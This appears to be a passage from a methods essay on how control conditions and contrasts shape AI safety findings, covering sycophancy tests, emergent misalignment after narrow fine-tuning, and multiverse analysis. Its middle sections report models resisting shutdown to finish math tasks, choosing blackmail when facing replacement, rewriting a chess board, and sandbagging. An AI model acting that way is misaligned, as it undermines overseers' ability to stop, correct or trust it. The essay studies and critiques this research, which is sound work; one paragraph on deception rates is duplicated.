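Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, varied the form of a user's message while keeping its content the same. They began with 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten assertions. Some stated the claim plainly, while others began with "I believe" or "I am convinced", or attributed the same belief or conviction to "the user". Every version had a negative counterpart. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 questions and assertions ten times, and two AI judges scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

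Questions produced almost no sycophancy, and assertions scored 24 percentage points higher. Among the assertions, plain statements produced the least sycophancy, beliefs produced more, and convictions produced slightly more than beliefs. Assertions worded with "I" also scored higher than those worded with "the user", which supports the suspicion about the two voices in SycEval's scripts.

The difference in scores between questions and assertions is hard to interpret. The scoring rubric includes excessive agreement, avoiding disagreement and alignment with the user's preferences. A neutral question contains no opinion to agree with, so the same answer could earn a lower score after a question than after an assertion. This is less of a problem when comparing assertions with each other. The negative versions could also be used to test more directly whether the model supports a claim when the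 user asserts it and rejects the same claim when the user denies it.

The researchers also tried telling the models to rephrase an assertion as a question before answering. This reduced sycophancy more than telling them not to be sycophantic. The control prompt had the same structure but neither instruction, so the improvement doesn't come merely from adding a list of steps. The researchers caution that all the prompts were synthetic and each conversation had only one turn.

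Researchers don't have to make one prompt the control for all the others. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, gave nine open models the same situations in eight versions. One was neutral, and the others added cues such as distress, confidence or a request for reassurance. Besides the sycophancy rate on the neutral version, they calculated how often two versions of the same situation got different results. If the model is sycophantic in *m* of the eight versions, this sensitivity score is

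$$\frac{m(8 - m)}{28},$$

because eight versions make 28 pairs. A model that is always sycophantic scores 0, and one that is sycophantic in half of the versions scores 0.57. The neutral rate and the sensitivity score often ranked models differently, so a model with a moderate rate on neutral prompts could still change its judgment easily under social pressure.

Comparing every pair of versions removes the need to choose a single control, but the result still depends on which versions are included. One of the eight versions tells the model to judge independently. A model that obeys this instruction but is sycophantic in the other seven scores 0.25, while a model that ignores it and is sycophantic in all eight scores 0. The first model therefore looks less stable, although most people would prefer it.

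### Bad data, odd data and good data

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior after narrow fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other data. They can compare the resulting model with at least four others, and each comparison answers a different question:

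| Contrast | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| The model before fine-tuning | Everything the fine-tuning did, including any loss of skill |
| A model fine-tuned on the same prompts with good answers | The effect of giving bad answers instead of good ones |
| A model fine-tuned on odd but harmless answers | The effect of harmful content beyond that of unusual content |
| A model fine-tuned on the same bad answers with an innocent reason for them | The effect of the intent the data implies |

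As their main control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but presented it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, which suggests that the code alone was not responsible.

Fine-tuning on odd but harmless data can also cause some misaligned answers. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues repeated two informal experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning one copy on unpopular aesthetic preferences and another on scatological humor. The judge rated 5.88% of the first model's coherent answers as misaligned, and 4.52% of the second's. Neither dataset contained harmful advice, so researchers who find a rate of 5% or 6% after training a model on bad advice can't assume that the badness of the advice caused it.

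Other researchers can't subtract these figures from their own results as a constant, because the figures come from one small model and depend on the scoring. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues had different judges score identical answers, and changed whether a score exactly at the threshold counted as misaligned, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Each study would need to train its own odd but harmless control and score it the same way.

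Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran a larger comparison, fine-tuning eight open models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, using the same settings and random seed. They tested for eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out test prompts on the same subject as the training data.

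For each behavior, they compared the rate before fine-tuning, $r(M)$, with the rate afterward, $r(M')$:

$$\Delta = \frac{r(M') - r(M)}{1 - r(M)}.$$

The division expresses the increase as a share of the largest possible increase. A 20-point rise therefore gives a score of 0.2 if it starts from 0%, and 0.5 if it starts from 60%. Gemma-4-31B's deception score of 0.425 corresponds to a rise of only about 13 to 23 points, because the models' deception rates before fine-tuning ranged from 46% to 70%.

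The models' deception rates before fine-tuning ranged from 46% to 70%, so a score of 0.425 corresponds to a rise of only about 13 to 23 percentage points.

The scores, averaged over behaviors and datasets, ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. The matched models trained on good answers scored close to zero, so neither fine-tuning on these prompts nor the test prompts, some of which invite bad behavior, causes the effect by itself. Some of Ministral's score may reflect lost skill, since the model also scored 6.7 points lower on tests of knowledge, math and following instructions after fine-tuning. Qwen3.8-27B's low score may mean only that the fine-tuning method reached fewer parts of its unusual architecture.

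The near-zero controls need not conflict with the 5.88% and 4.52% from harmless data, because the two kinds of control remove different features of the bad answers. Good answers resemble what a model would have written anyway, so training on them may change it very little. Training on odd answers moves it further from its usual behavior without teaching it anything harmful. The bad answers in the thirteen datasets may be both more harmful than the good ones and further from the model's usual behavior. Training on the same prompts with odd but harmless answers would help to separate these two effects.

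### The same code with a different purpose

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, returned to the security-course control with Qwen2.5-14B. Nadaf calculated how much the weight change from the first step of fine-tuning would favor misaligned answers over aligned ones on unrelated prompts. With identical code, the insecure version favored misaligned answers more than the security-course version did on 69% of 75 groups of prompts. The difference was consistent but small, at about 7% of the effect the two versions shared.

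The same step looks very different under other contrasts. The table shows the cosine similarity between each direction of change and the direction that favors misaligned answers.

| Direction of change | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.0000029 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Ordinary harmless chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code with the link between prompts and answers destroyed | 0.0316 |

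Insecure code looks over 6,000 times more closely tied to misalignment than a random direction does, but slightly less closely tied than ordinary chat. Training on any real text seems to move the model somewhat in the misalignment direction, so a random direction is far too weak a control for claims about harmful data. Nadaf therefore bases the claim about intent on the paired comparison alone.

The difference didn't appear in the models' written answers. After fine-tuning, judges rated 1.8% to 5.2% of answers as misaligned for the insecure versions and 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational ones. The original model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts. Insecure code therefore looks harmful compared with the original model, but no worse than educational code. Nadaf trusts the probabilities more than these ratings, because the ratings took only about ten distinct values and a small change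 near the threshold can move the rate a lot. Still, the evidence that intent matters in this model comes from the start of training, not from its eventual behavior.

In another experiment, Nadaf blocked a small set of directions in the model's activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. But blocking the chosen directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data, which could itself explain the drop. A better control would block other directions that prevent the narrow learning to the same extent.

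### Resisting shutdown or finishing the task

Some models interfere with attempts to shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the most comprehensive test, by Schlatter and colleagues (2026). They gave thirteen models a series of math problems, which each model requested one at a time by running a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would run a script to shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

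An instruction to allow the shutdown lowered the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% with the added instruction to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted the task. The rate fell to 2% only with an instruction that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

A model might resist shutdown because it has a drive to survive, or because shutdown would stop it from finishing the problems it was asked to solve. The original scenario can't distinguish these explanations, since both predict resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, built a similar scenario and varied its conditions, testing Gemini 2.5 Pro first. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem, so their rates aren't comparable with those of Schlatter and colleagues.

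| Condition | Compliance by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| Shutdown interrupts the task | 7% |
| The same, with advance instructions to allow shutdown | 84% |
| The same, with shutdown explicitly ahead of the task and an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The last two conditions are the most informative because a model with a strong drive to survive should resist shutdown even after finishing its work, and should resist more when it faces replacement. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs of each condition, so its true rate of resistance in each is probably below about 0.3%. o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each.

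Gemini's reasoning suggested another source of confusion. In a third of the runs where it didn't comply in the original scenario, its reasoning included speculation that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. With an advance instruction, Gemini failed to comply in fewer runs, but 89% of those runs included the same speculation.

The clearer instructions both put shutdown first and explained that complying meant requesting the next problem, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also left out Grok 4, the model whose behavior is hardest to attribute to ambiguity. Grok 4 resisted shutdown two thirds of the time despite a fairly clear instruction to allow it even if it interrupted the task.

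One member of the original study's team has since replied that they never claimed to have found a survival drive, and that much of the resistance comes from something like a drive to complete tasks. The two sides disagree less about this explanation than about how worrying the resistance is. According to the theory of instrumental convergence, staying in operation helps an agent achieve almost any goal, so an agent can resist shutdown without valuing its own survival. On this view, it is still worrying when a model disables a shutdown script to finish its math problems.

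Rajamanoharan and Nanda see a risk of accidents here, but little evidence that the models have goals of their own. If a sentence in the prompt can make models accept shutdown, developers have a practical remedy. Critics answer that nobody can write such a sentence for every situation where finishing a task might conflict with what people want. The experiments can't settle this, because they test instructions in a scenario the researchers already know about. Thorstad adds that none of the tasks involved serious harm, so the results are weak evidence about whether a model would resist shutdown during a catastrophe.

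Removing a goal conflict doesn't always stop models from misbehaving. In a study by Lynch and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, models read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to replace them and was having an affair. Most models still chose blackmail when they had no assigned goal and the emails said that the replacement would have the same priorities. This control weakens the explanation that the models were only trying to finish a task. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the remaining behavior came from a desire for self-preservation, poor reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion that the scenario was artificial.

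### When a study needs a control

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that missing controls are common in research on scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals). It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and many people took this as a new compound word. But researchers hadn't measured how often such combinations would occur by chance. When Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting many of them.

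Summerfield and colleagues argue that many studies of scheming compare a model's behavior with perfect behavior, as the first version of the self-preference test did with Llama. A model can fall short of perfection by making a mistake. One study of chess, for example, counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, although some may have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues accept the study's conclusion about o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

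A study can also have a control that tests the wrong explanation. In one study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly and compared its answers with those of a model told to answer correctly. The difference shows that models can underperform on request, but not that they would do so on their own, because a model that just follows instructions would give the same result.

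Summerfield and colleagues also suggest changing the cover story. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better. Nobody would call the model dangerous for wavering between them, but the conflict has the same structure as one between solving problems and shutting down. An experimenter could measure how often the model departs from its instructions in each story. If it does so 30% of the time with the desserts and 35% with the shutdown, most of the behavior comes from conflicting instructions. If the figures are 5% and 35%, the shutdown itself matters much more. The comparison is fair only if the two conflicts are equally strong.

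The best reply to this criticism is that researchers don't need a control to show that a behavior can occur. A model that overwrites a shutdown script once is capable of doing so, whatever it does in other conditions. A study of insider trading by an AI agent described its single scenario as an "existence proof" for this reason. Such results are useful to a developer who had assumed the behavior was impossible, and a contrived scenario may be the quickest way to find such behavior.

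The reply works for behavior that someone can recognize without knowing its cause. "The model overwrote the script" describes such behavior, but "the model tried to save itself" and "the model schemed" include explanations. Explanations need a comparison with a case where the supposed cause is absent. Position similarly asks for different evidence for claims about behavior and claims about causes. Summerfield and colleagues don't reject existence proofs, but they point out that later papers and news reports often cite them as evidence for stronger claims.

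An estimate of how often a behavior occurs in real use may not need a control, but it does need prompts that resemble real use. The scenario in the blackmail study put the model under heavy pressure and ruled out other ways to reach its goal. The resulting rate describes that scenario, and even a perfectly matched control would not make it an estimate of how often models would resort to blackmail in ordinary offices.

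### Compared with which people?

Words such as "sycophancy" and "deception" come from descriptions of people, so human behavior in the same test is a natural comparison, but few studies include one. *Position* cites a review in which eight of nine safety benchmarks had no human baseline. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, found that none of the sycophancy measures they reviewed tested how people perceive the model's behavior, although sycophancy is supposed to win approval. They suggest calling the behavior "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" when a study hasn't measured those perceptions.

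Adding a human comparison group would require choosing which people to include. Suppose a model gives up 20% of its correct medical answers when a user objects, while experienced doctors give up 5% and first-year students 40%. The model could look sycophantic compared with the doctors but stubborn compared with the students. A hospital that wants to use the model in place of a doctor's advice should compare it with doctors. The comparison also depends on whether the people are talking to a patient or a senior colleague, and on whether they lose anything by being wrong.

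Huang and colleagues use human judgments as a standard in one dataset, which contains posts from an online forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault. They chose posts where the community had blamed the writer, and counted a model as sycophantic if it took the writer's side. But a model that is lenient toward everyone would also take the writer's side. Asking it about the same conflicts as described by the other person would help separate leniency from sycophancy. Forum members may also be harsher than a writer's friends or a counselor, so a different group of judges could change which answers count as sycophantic.

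The argument about shutdown also uses imagined people for comparison. One is a student who takes a math quiz after being told that someone may come to take the pen and that the student should allow it. It would be strange for that student to hide the pen. Another is an escape room player who finds the next key and hears a voice announce that taking it will end the game. Many players would assume the announcement was part of the puzzle and look for a way around it. Researchers could run both scenarios with volunteers to measure how often people resist an interruption when their survival isn't at stake.

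## How to choose and report a contrast

Short and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multicurious* that choices of method are often defensible but rarely rest on strong theory. Researchers who want a better reason for their choice of contrast can follow one of five policies.

| Policy | Best case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Find a neutral contrast | The model learned in training to treat some input as empty, such as a mask token | Most inputs that look neutral to people aren't neutral to the model |
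| Derive the contrast from the question | The question already contains a "rather than", such as whether to replace one model with another | A vague question leaves several contrasts open, and researchers can reword it after seeing the results |
| Average over many contrasts | The contrasts are a sample from a population that matters, such as real users' messages | The average depends on the weights and can hide opposite effects |
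| Fix one contrast by convention | Many groups need comparable scores | Everyone inherits the same confound, and the convention can stop suiting newer models |
| Report every defensible contrast | The decision is costly to reverse | It takes more work, and someone still has to decide what is defensible |

Researchers can combine these policies, since starting from the question usually narrows the options but leaves more than one. In the invented drug-dose example, the hospital needs a comparison with people who state no profession, but their messages could be worded in many ways. The team could use the most common wording among real users, or average over a sample of real messages, as expected gradients does with baselines. An average is fairly safe here because all the remaining options answer the hospital's question.

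### Matching the policy to the purpose

Exploratory researchers are looking for something worth testing, and they can miss it if they use only one contrast. They can reasonably try several very different contrasts and change them freely, but the results are then only hypotheses. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues accept this kind of work as long as researchers label it exploratory.

A causal claim needs the contrast its wording implies. "The honesty training made the model more honest" implies a comparison with the same model without that training, and averaging in other models would obscure the training's effect. Sometimes nobody has run the necessary condition and the researcher has to create it, as in the re-examination of SycEval.

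Rankings need the same contrast for every model, so it is best to set one by convention. There should still be a reason for the choice, such as that a mid-performing anchor is informative. Repeating part of the evaluation with a second contrast would show which positions in the ranking depend on the first contrast.

When deciding whether to release a model, developers should report every defensible contrast that bears on the decision, because the worst plausible result matters as well as the typical one. Suppose a developer will release a model only if the threat of shutdown raises its sabotage rate by less than 5 percentage points over a control condition. Four equally good controls give increases of 1, 2, 2 and 9 points. The average of 3.5 is below the limit, but the developer should find out why one control gives 9 before releasing the model.

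The largest of many estimates also tends to be too large. If the true increase were 2 points under each of 20 controls, and each estimate had a standard error of 2 points, the highest estimate would average about 5.7 points. The developer can correct for this by rerunning the worst case on new prompts and using only the new result.

Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, propose a way to measure how much one choice matters, either on average or at worst. They hold all the other choices fixed, switch only the choice of interest, and record how far the result moves. If *b* is one setting of the other choices and *f*(*j*, *b*) is the result with option *j*, the importance of choice *i* is

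$$\text{importance}_i = \Lambda_{b}\big(\Phi(\{f(j, b)\}_{j})\big),$$

where Φ measures the spread across the options, such as the range, and Λ summarizes the spreads, such as by their mean or maximum. Suppose the sabotage test can use either of two controls and either of two AI judges. With one judge, the controls give increases of 4 and 5 points, and with the other they give 4 and 14. Switching the control moves the result by 1 point or 10, so its importance is 5.5 on average and 10 at worst.

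The evidence a decision requires also depends on what is at stake. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues suggest that evidence of a behavior in one setup can be enough to justify monitoring. To support restrictions on deployment, researchers should show that the behavior has harmful effects across reasonable variations in prompts, users and settings. If a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) has to hold in new conditions, evidence about causes is appropriate. They offer these pairings as a rough guide, because the right threshold also depends on whether a false alarm or a missed danger would do more harm.

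### Multiverse analysis

*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) introduced multiverse analysis. Researchers list the decisions they could have made differently and the legitimate alternatives for each, then run the analysis with every combination that makes sense.

Steegen and colleagues demonstrated this on the fertility and voting study that Gelman and Loken had discussed. That study also reported that fertility was related to how religious women were, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships (p = .012 in its first sample). The multiverse varied which days of the menstrual cycle counted as high and low fertility, how to estimate the next period, who counted as single, and two rules for excluding participants. Most of the alternatives came from the same research group's other papers. In the first sample, only 7 of the 120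 sensible combinations gave a significant result.

A second, larger sample gave a significant result in 88 of 210 combinations, and the result depended heavily on which days were compared. The original comparison of days 7–14 with days 17–25 usually gave a significant result, unless women who were dating one partner counted as being in a relationship. Comparing days 9–17 with all other days usually did not. The two comparisons use different high-fertility days as well as different contrasts, so they can't show how much the contrast alone mattered.

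Steegen and colleagues recommend using such results to "deflate the multiverse" by improving the theory or the measurement so that fewer choices are arbitrary. For example, one questionnaire option covered both casual dating and exclusive relationships, and a clearer option would have reduced the 120 combinations to 40.

AI researchers can do the same. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues scored one set of answers from a model fine-tuned on legal data, the rate of misalignment was 26.9% or 42.0%, depending on whether a score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned. When they instead averaged the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities, the rate was 32.7% under either rule.

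### Specification curves and the 3,072 analyses

A table of several hundred results is hard to read, so researchers often plot them as a specification curve, a method that Simonsohn and colleagues introduced. The upper part of the plot has one point per analysis, ordered from lowest estimate to highest. The lower part has a row for each option, with a mark under every analysis that used it. If the marks for a black baseline cluster on the right, that baseline is associated with high estimates. Marks spread evenly along the row suggest that the option makes little difference. The full method also includes a joint test of all the results.

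*Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (Cassee and Feldt, 2025) used a similar plot to re-examine a study that Cassee co-wrote. The original study followed 685 software projects before and after they adopted continuous integration, which tests new code automatically. It found that developers discussed each other's code less afterward but changed it just as much. The study compared each project with its own past, so the researchers had to decide how many months to include, how to divide them into periods, and how many days around the switch to leave out.

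Cassee and Feldt varied nine decisions, including these, and ran 3,072 analyses. Only six matched the original on all outcomes. About a third failed to confirm at least one original claim, about a third gave at least one result they classed as opposite, and in about a third the software could not fit at least one statistical model.

Six matches in 3,072 analyses is less alarming than it sounds, because a match required all twelve results (three for each of four outcomes) to have the same sign and significance as before. If each result agreed 60% of the time, independently of the others, all twelve would agree in 0.2% of analyses, which is the share Cassee and Feldt found. About 20% of analyses matched on each of the two measures of discussion taken alone. The "opposite" group also includes analyses that found an effect where the original had found none, which isn't a reversal.

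Still, some arbitrary choices had a large effect. Changing only the length of the periods changed the overall outcome in 86.3% of cases, and even rounding the data differently changed it in about 2%. All six analyses that matched the original results used 45-day periods, but the original study used 30-day periods, so the original settings seem not to have reproduced the original results. Some of the mismatches may therefore come from differences in the rerun rather than from the alternative choices.

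Other findings are more robust. Linde and colleagues ran 144 versions of a study of whether countries that trade more with China publish more news about it. The estimated relationship was positive in all of them, although some intervals included zero.

### A model that is "more honest"

This example and its numbers are invented. A company says its new sales chatbot is more honest than the old one. Testers give the chatbot a sales target and a fact sheet that lists a product's faults, then ask it 4,000 questions about the product. They count an answer as correct if it agrees with the fact sheet. The new chatbot answers 80% correctly, and the testers compare this result with four contrasts.

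| Contrast | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, same test | 80 − 73 | +7 points | Will customers get more correct answers if the company switches models? |
| New model before its honesty training, same test | 80 − 74 | +6 points | Did the training make its answers more accurate? |
| Old model's published score, obtained with instructions to stress the product's strengths | 80 − 60 | +20 points | None about the model alone |
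| Each model without the sales target | (80 − 98) − (73 − 85) | −6 points | Does sales pressure distort the new model's answers less? |

With 4,000 answers per condition, the standard errors are about 1 point, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the change of sign.

The testers should drop the published score as a comparison because the instructions changed along with the model. That reason would be just as good if the score had fallen by 20 points instead of rising by 20. The old model scores 73% with the new instructions, so 13 of the 20 points come from the instructions and 7 from the model. The published score would suit a claim about the whole product, since customers experience both changes.

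The negative result matters most when a report calls a model "honest". A chatbot can contradict the fact sheet by mistake or to make a sale. If it has no sales target, it has little reason to mislead, so most of its errors are probably accidental. Without the target, the new model gets 2% of questions wrong and the old one 15%. Adding the target lowers the new model's accuracy by 18 points and the old model's by 12. The new model still gives more correct answers with the target, but only because it was so much more accurate without one.

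The new model also loses a larger share of its correct answers, 18% compared with 14%, so having more correct answers to lose does not fully explain its larger loss.

A fair summary would be: "Under sales pressure, the new model answers correctly 80% of the time, compared with 73% for the old one. However, the pressure lowers the new model's accuracy by 18 points and the old model's by 12. We excluded the old model's published score because it used different instructions." The company shouldn't say that the new model is more honest, because accuracy explains its advantage.

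### Which contrasts belong in the set

Critics of multiverse analysis object that anyone can make a finding look fragile by adding poor analysis options. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, describe a case from political science. A reanalysis of a very large multiverse found that many of its models were unjustified once the research question was clear, and that those models had produced much of the variation in results.

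Padding can also make a finding look stronger. Three of the four contrasts in the honesty example give a positive result. If the testers added ten rewordings of the comparison with the old model, 13 of the 14 contrasts would be positive, but the testers would have learned almost nothing new.

The best protection is to give a reason for each option. Cassee and Feldt rank reasons on five levels. From lowest to highest, they are an unexamined software default, convention, general rules of thumb, properties of the data, and a causal theory of the subject. A researcher who uses a zero baseline because the software does is on the lowest level, while one who first checks that the model's output there is near zero is on the fourth. Because the ranking covers only the kind of reason, a weak causal theory could still lead to a bad contrast.

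Readers can also remove the options they distrust and recount the matches. A reader might think that periods of 7 and 15 days are too short for the software study. If the analyses were spread evenly over the four period lengths, removing those two would leave 1,536 analyses, of which 6 (0.4%) would match the original. Even among the analyses with 45-day periods, only 0.8% would match, so short periods don't explain why so few matched.

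A related objection is that the options aren't equally credible. Rohrer and colleagues warn of an "illusion of probability", in which readers assume that the most common result is the most likely to be right. How common a result is depends partly on how many similar options the researchers listed. Researchers can instead treat every result from a justified analysis as possible, without calling any probable. They can also give more weight to the more plausible options, which the method of Rewolinski and colleagues allows. The weights are a matter of judgment, so researchers should publish the separate results so that readers can apply their own weights.

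Averaging is a more serious problem when the options answer different questions. The four results in the honesty example average +6.75 points, but that figure doesn't measure anything of interest. Dropping the confounded contrast gives +2.3, which has the same problem. The solution is to sort the contrasts by question and combine only those that share an estimand. It can be hard to tell whether two options share one. Rohrer and colleagues say this uncertainty is probably common, and that researchers who follow the standard advice will in that case have to run several multiverses.

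Analysts can still disagree after the question is fixed. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents analyze three datasets, each with a set hypothesis and estimand. The agents chose different variables and statistical models, and often disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis. In a study of television news and political views, the estimates ranged from negative to positive, even among analyses that passed an audit by another AI model.

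People also disagree about which options to include. Rohrer and colleagues describe two specification curve analyses of the same data on teenagers' well-being. One team concluded that the link with digital technology was small. The other team doubted some of those choices and found a substantial negative link between social media and girls' well-being. The second conclusion covers only girls and social media, so part of the disagreement may come from a change of estimand.

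Rohrer and colleagues conclude that a multiverse analysis is a valuable reminder that any analysis could have been done differently, but that researchers shouldn't take it too seriously as a way to resolve uncertainty. This view is sensible for contrasts too. If a result changes sign between two contrasts for the same question, researchers need to explain why, and counting how many contrasts fall on each side doesn't do that.

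### Preregistration and held-out contrasts

To preregister a study, researchers publish their hypothesis, contrast and planned analysis before they collect data. This prevents them from choosing the contrast based on the results, whether deliberately or in good faith.

A preregistered contrast can still be a poor one. Steegen and colleagues point out that a preregistered result comes from one combination of choices, so readers can't tell what results the others would have given. Researchers can instead preregister a set of contrasts. Linde and colleagues recommend this for "mini-multiverses", which save computation by covering only the most important combinations. Their reason is that deciding which combinations are important is itself a researcher degree of freedom. Saving computation matters most when each contrast requires a new training run, as with rejected responses in preference data.

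The main drawback of preregistration is that it reduces flexibility. A team may register a corrupted prompt and then find that it barely changes the model's answer, which makes the patching scores unstable. The team can switch to another prompt, but should report the change and treat the new result as exploratory. A small pilot on prompts that the main study won't use makes this problem less likely.

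Preregistration is also easier to get around with language models than with human participants, because anyone can test a public model in an afternoon and write the plan afterward. A plan registered before the model's release would be more convincing.

A held-out contrast is one that researchers set aside while developing a method and use only for the final test. It guards against tuning the method to a particular contrast. For example, a team could develop a deception probe on honest and deceptive instructions and hold out sarcasm, where the model says false things without trying to fool anyone. New examples of the same two instructions wouldn't be enough, because they would contain the same confounds. The stress tests in *Position* served as held-out contrasts for two published probes.

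Held-out contrasts take time to write, and each one provides a clean test only once. If the probe fails on sarcasm and the team retrains it until it passes, sarcasm becomes part of the development data, and the team needs another contrast for the final test. The method can also detect only problems that someone thought to test for.

### Two checklists

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items to report in any attribution study. Five of them bear on the contrast:

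- the baseline, or the distribution of baselines and the number of samples from it
- what it means for a feature to be absent
- the path from the baseline to the input, and the number of steps along it
- a measure of how stable the attributions are
- the known ways the method can fail in this setting

Researchers need to explain what they mean by a feature being absent. To remove an applicant's income from a credit model, a researcher could replace it with the income of a random applicant or with an income predicted from the applicant's other details. If income is closely related to those details, the two approaches can give very different attributions.

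Sarpong and Commey show how short such a report can be. Their example for an image classifier specifies a blurred copy of the image as the baseline, the amount of blur, and a straight path with 200 steps. Another researcher could repeat the analysis from this description, but it omits why they chose a blurred image and what a black one would have shown. The example's stability measure concerns small changes to the input, so it wouldn't show whether the attributions depend on the baseline.

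They also recommend several checks before reporting that two attribution methods disagree. Researchers should confirm that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, compare their baselines and definitions of absence, and measure the approximation error in each. The methods count as truly disagreeing only if they still differ after these checks.

*Position* gives a checklist for studies of behavior such as deception and sycophancy. Researchers who follow it list two to five other explanations for the behavior they expect to find. They match the two sides of contrasting datasets on obvious confounders such as topic, length, tone and style, and they include negative controls, which are cases that look like the target behavior but aren't. They also reword the prompts, including in negated form, and run at least one control with an unusual but harmless change.

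This checklist also recommends reporting where an effect disappears or changes sign, but requires this only for claims about causes and mechanisms. The company with the sales chatbot makes a claim about behavior, so it could leave out the negative result without breaking this rule. The requirement would be more useful if it applied to all claims.

Neither checklist has an explicit item for the result under a second contrast, although Gupta, Nutter and colleagues recommend generally that researchers test the effect of their design choices. Authors could fill this gap with two sentences, one explaining why they chose the contrast and the other reporting the result under the most plausible alternative.

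### What researchers do now

Some researchers already vary these choices. Cassee and Feldt cite work by Bell and colleagues that applies the multiverse idea to the design of machine-learning benchmarks. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues praise a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues for systematically varying its prompts and models, but say that experiments on human-like misbehavior in AI "routinely report single configurations". They base this on their reading of the literature, not a count, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

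Reporting a single contrast isn't evidence that anyone chose it for its result. Rewolinski and colleagues cite a project in which independent analysts reanalyzed the original data behind 100 published social science findings. Of the reanalyses, 34% closely matched the original result, and 26% found no effect or an opposite effect. The project shows how much the results depended on analysts' choices, but not why the original researchers made the choices they did.

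Bertran and colleagues show how easy selective analysis could become with AI. They gave AI agents different prompts, ranging from one that expressed a belief that the hypothesis was implausible to one that explicitly encouraged a search for supporting results. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these extremes, depending on the dataset. Telling the agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a much smaller difference. The audit rejected more than half of the analyses by agents encouraged to look for support, but the difference between prompts persisted among the analyses that passed. Bertran and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish the prompts behind AI-generated analyses, along with multiverse-style results.

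That experiment shows what a motivated analyst can do, but it isn't direct evidence that alignment researchers choose contrasts because of the results they give. To test this, an investigator could take 40 published studies, identify four defensible contrasts for each study's question, including the published one, and rerun them all. If the published contrast were no more likely than the others to give the largest effect, it would do so in about 10 studies. If it did so in 20, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Even then, some researchers may have had a good reason to choose the most sensitive contrast, so the investigator would also need to compare their papers with preregistered plans or records of earlier experiments.
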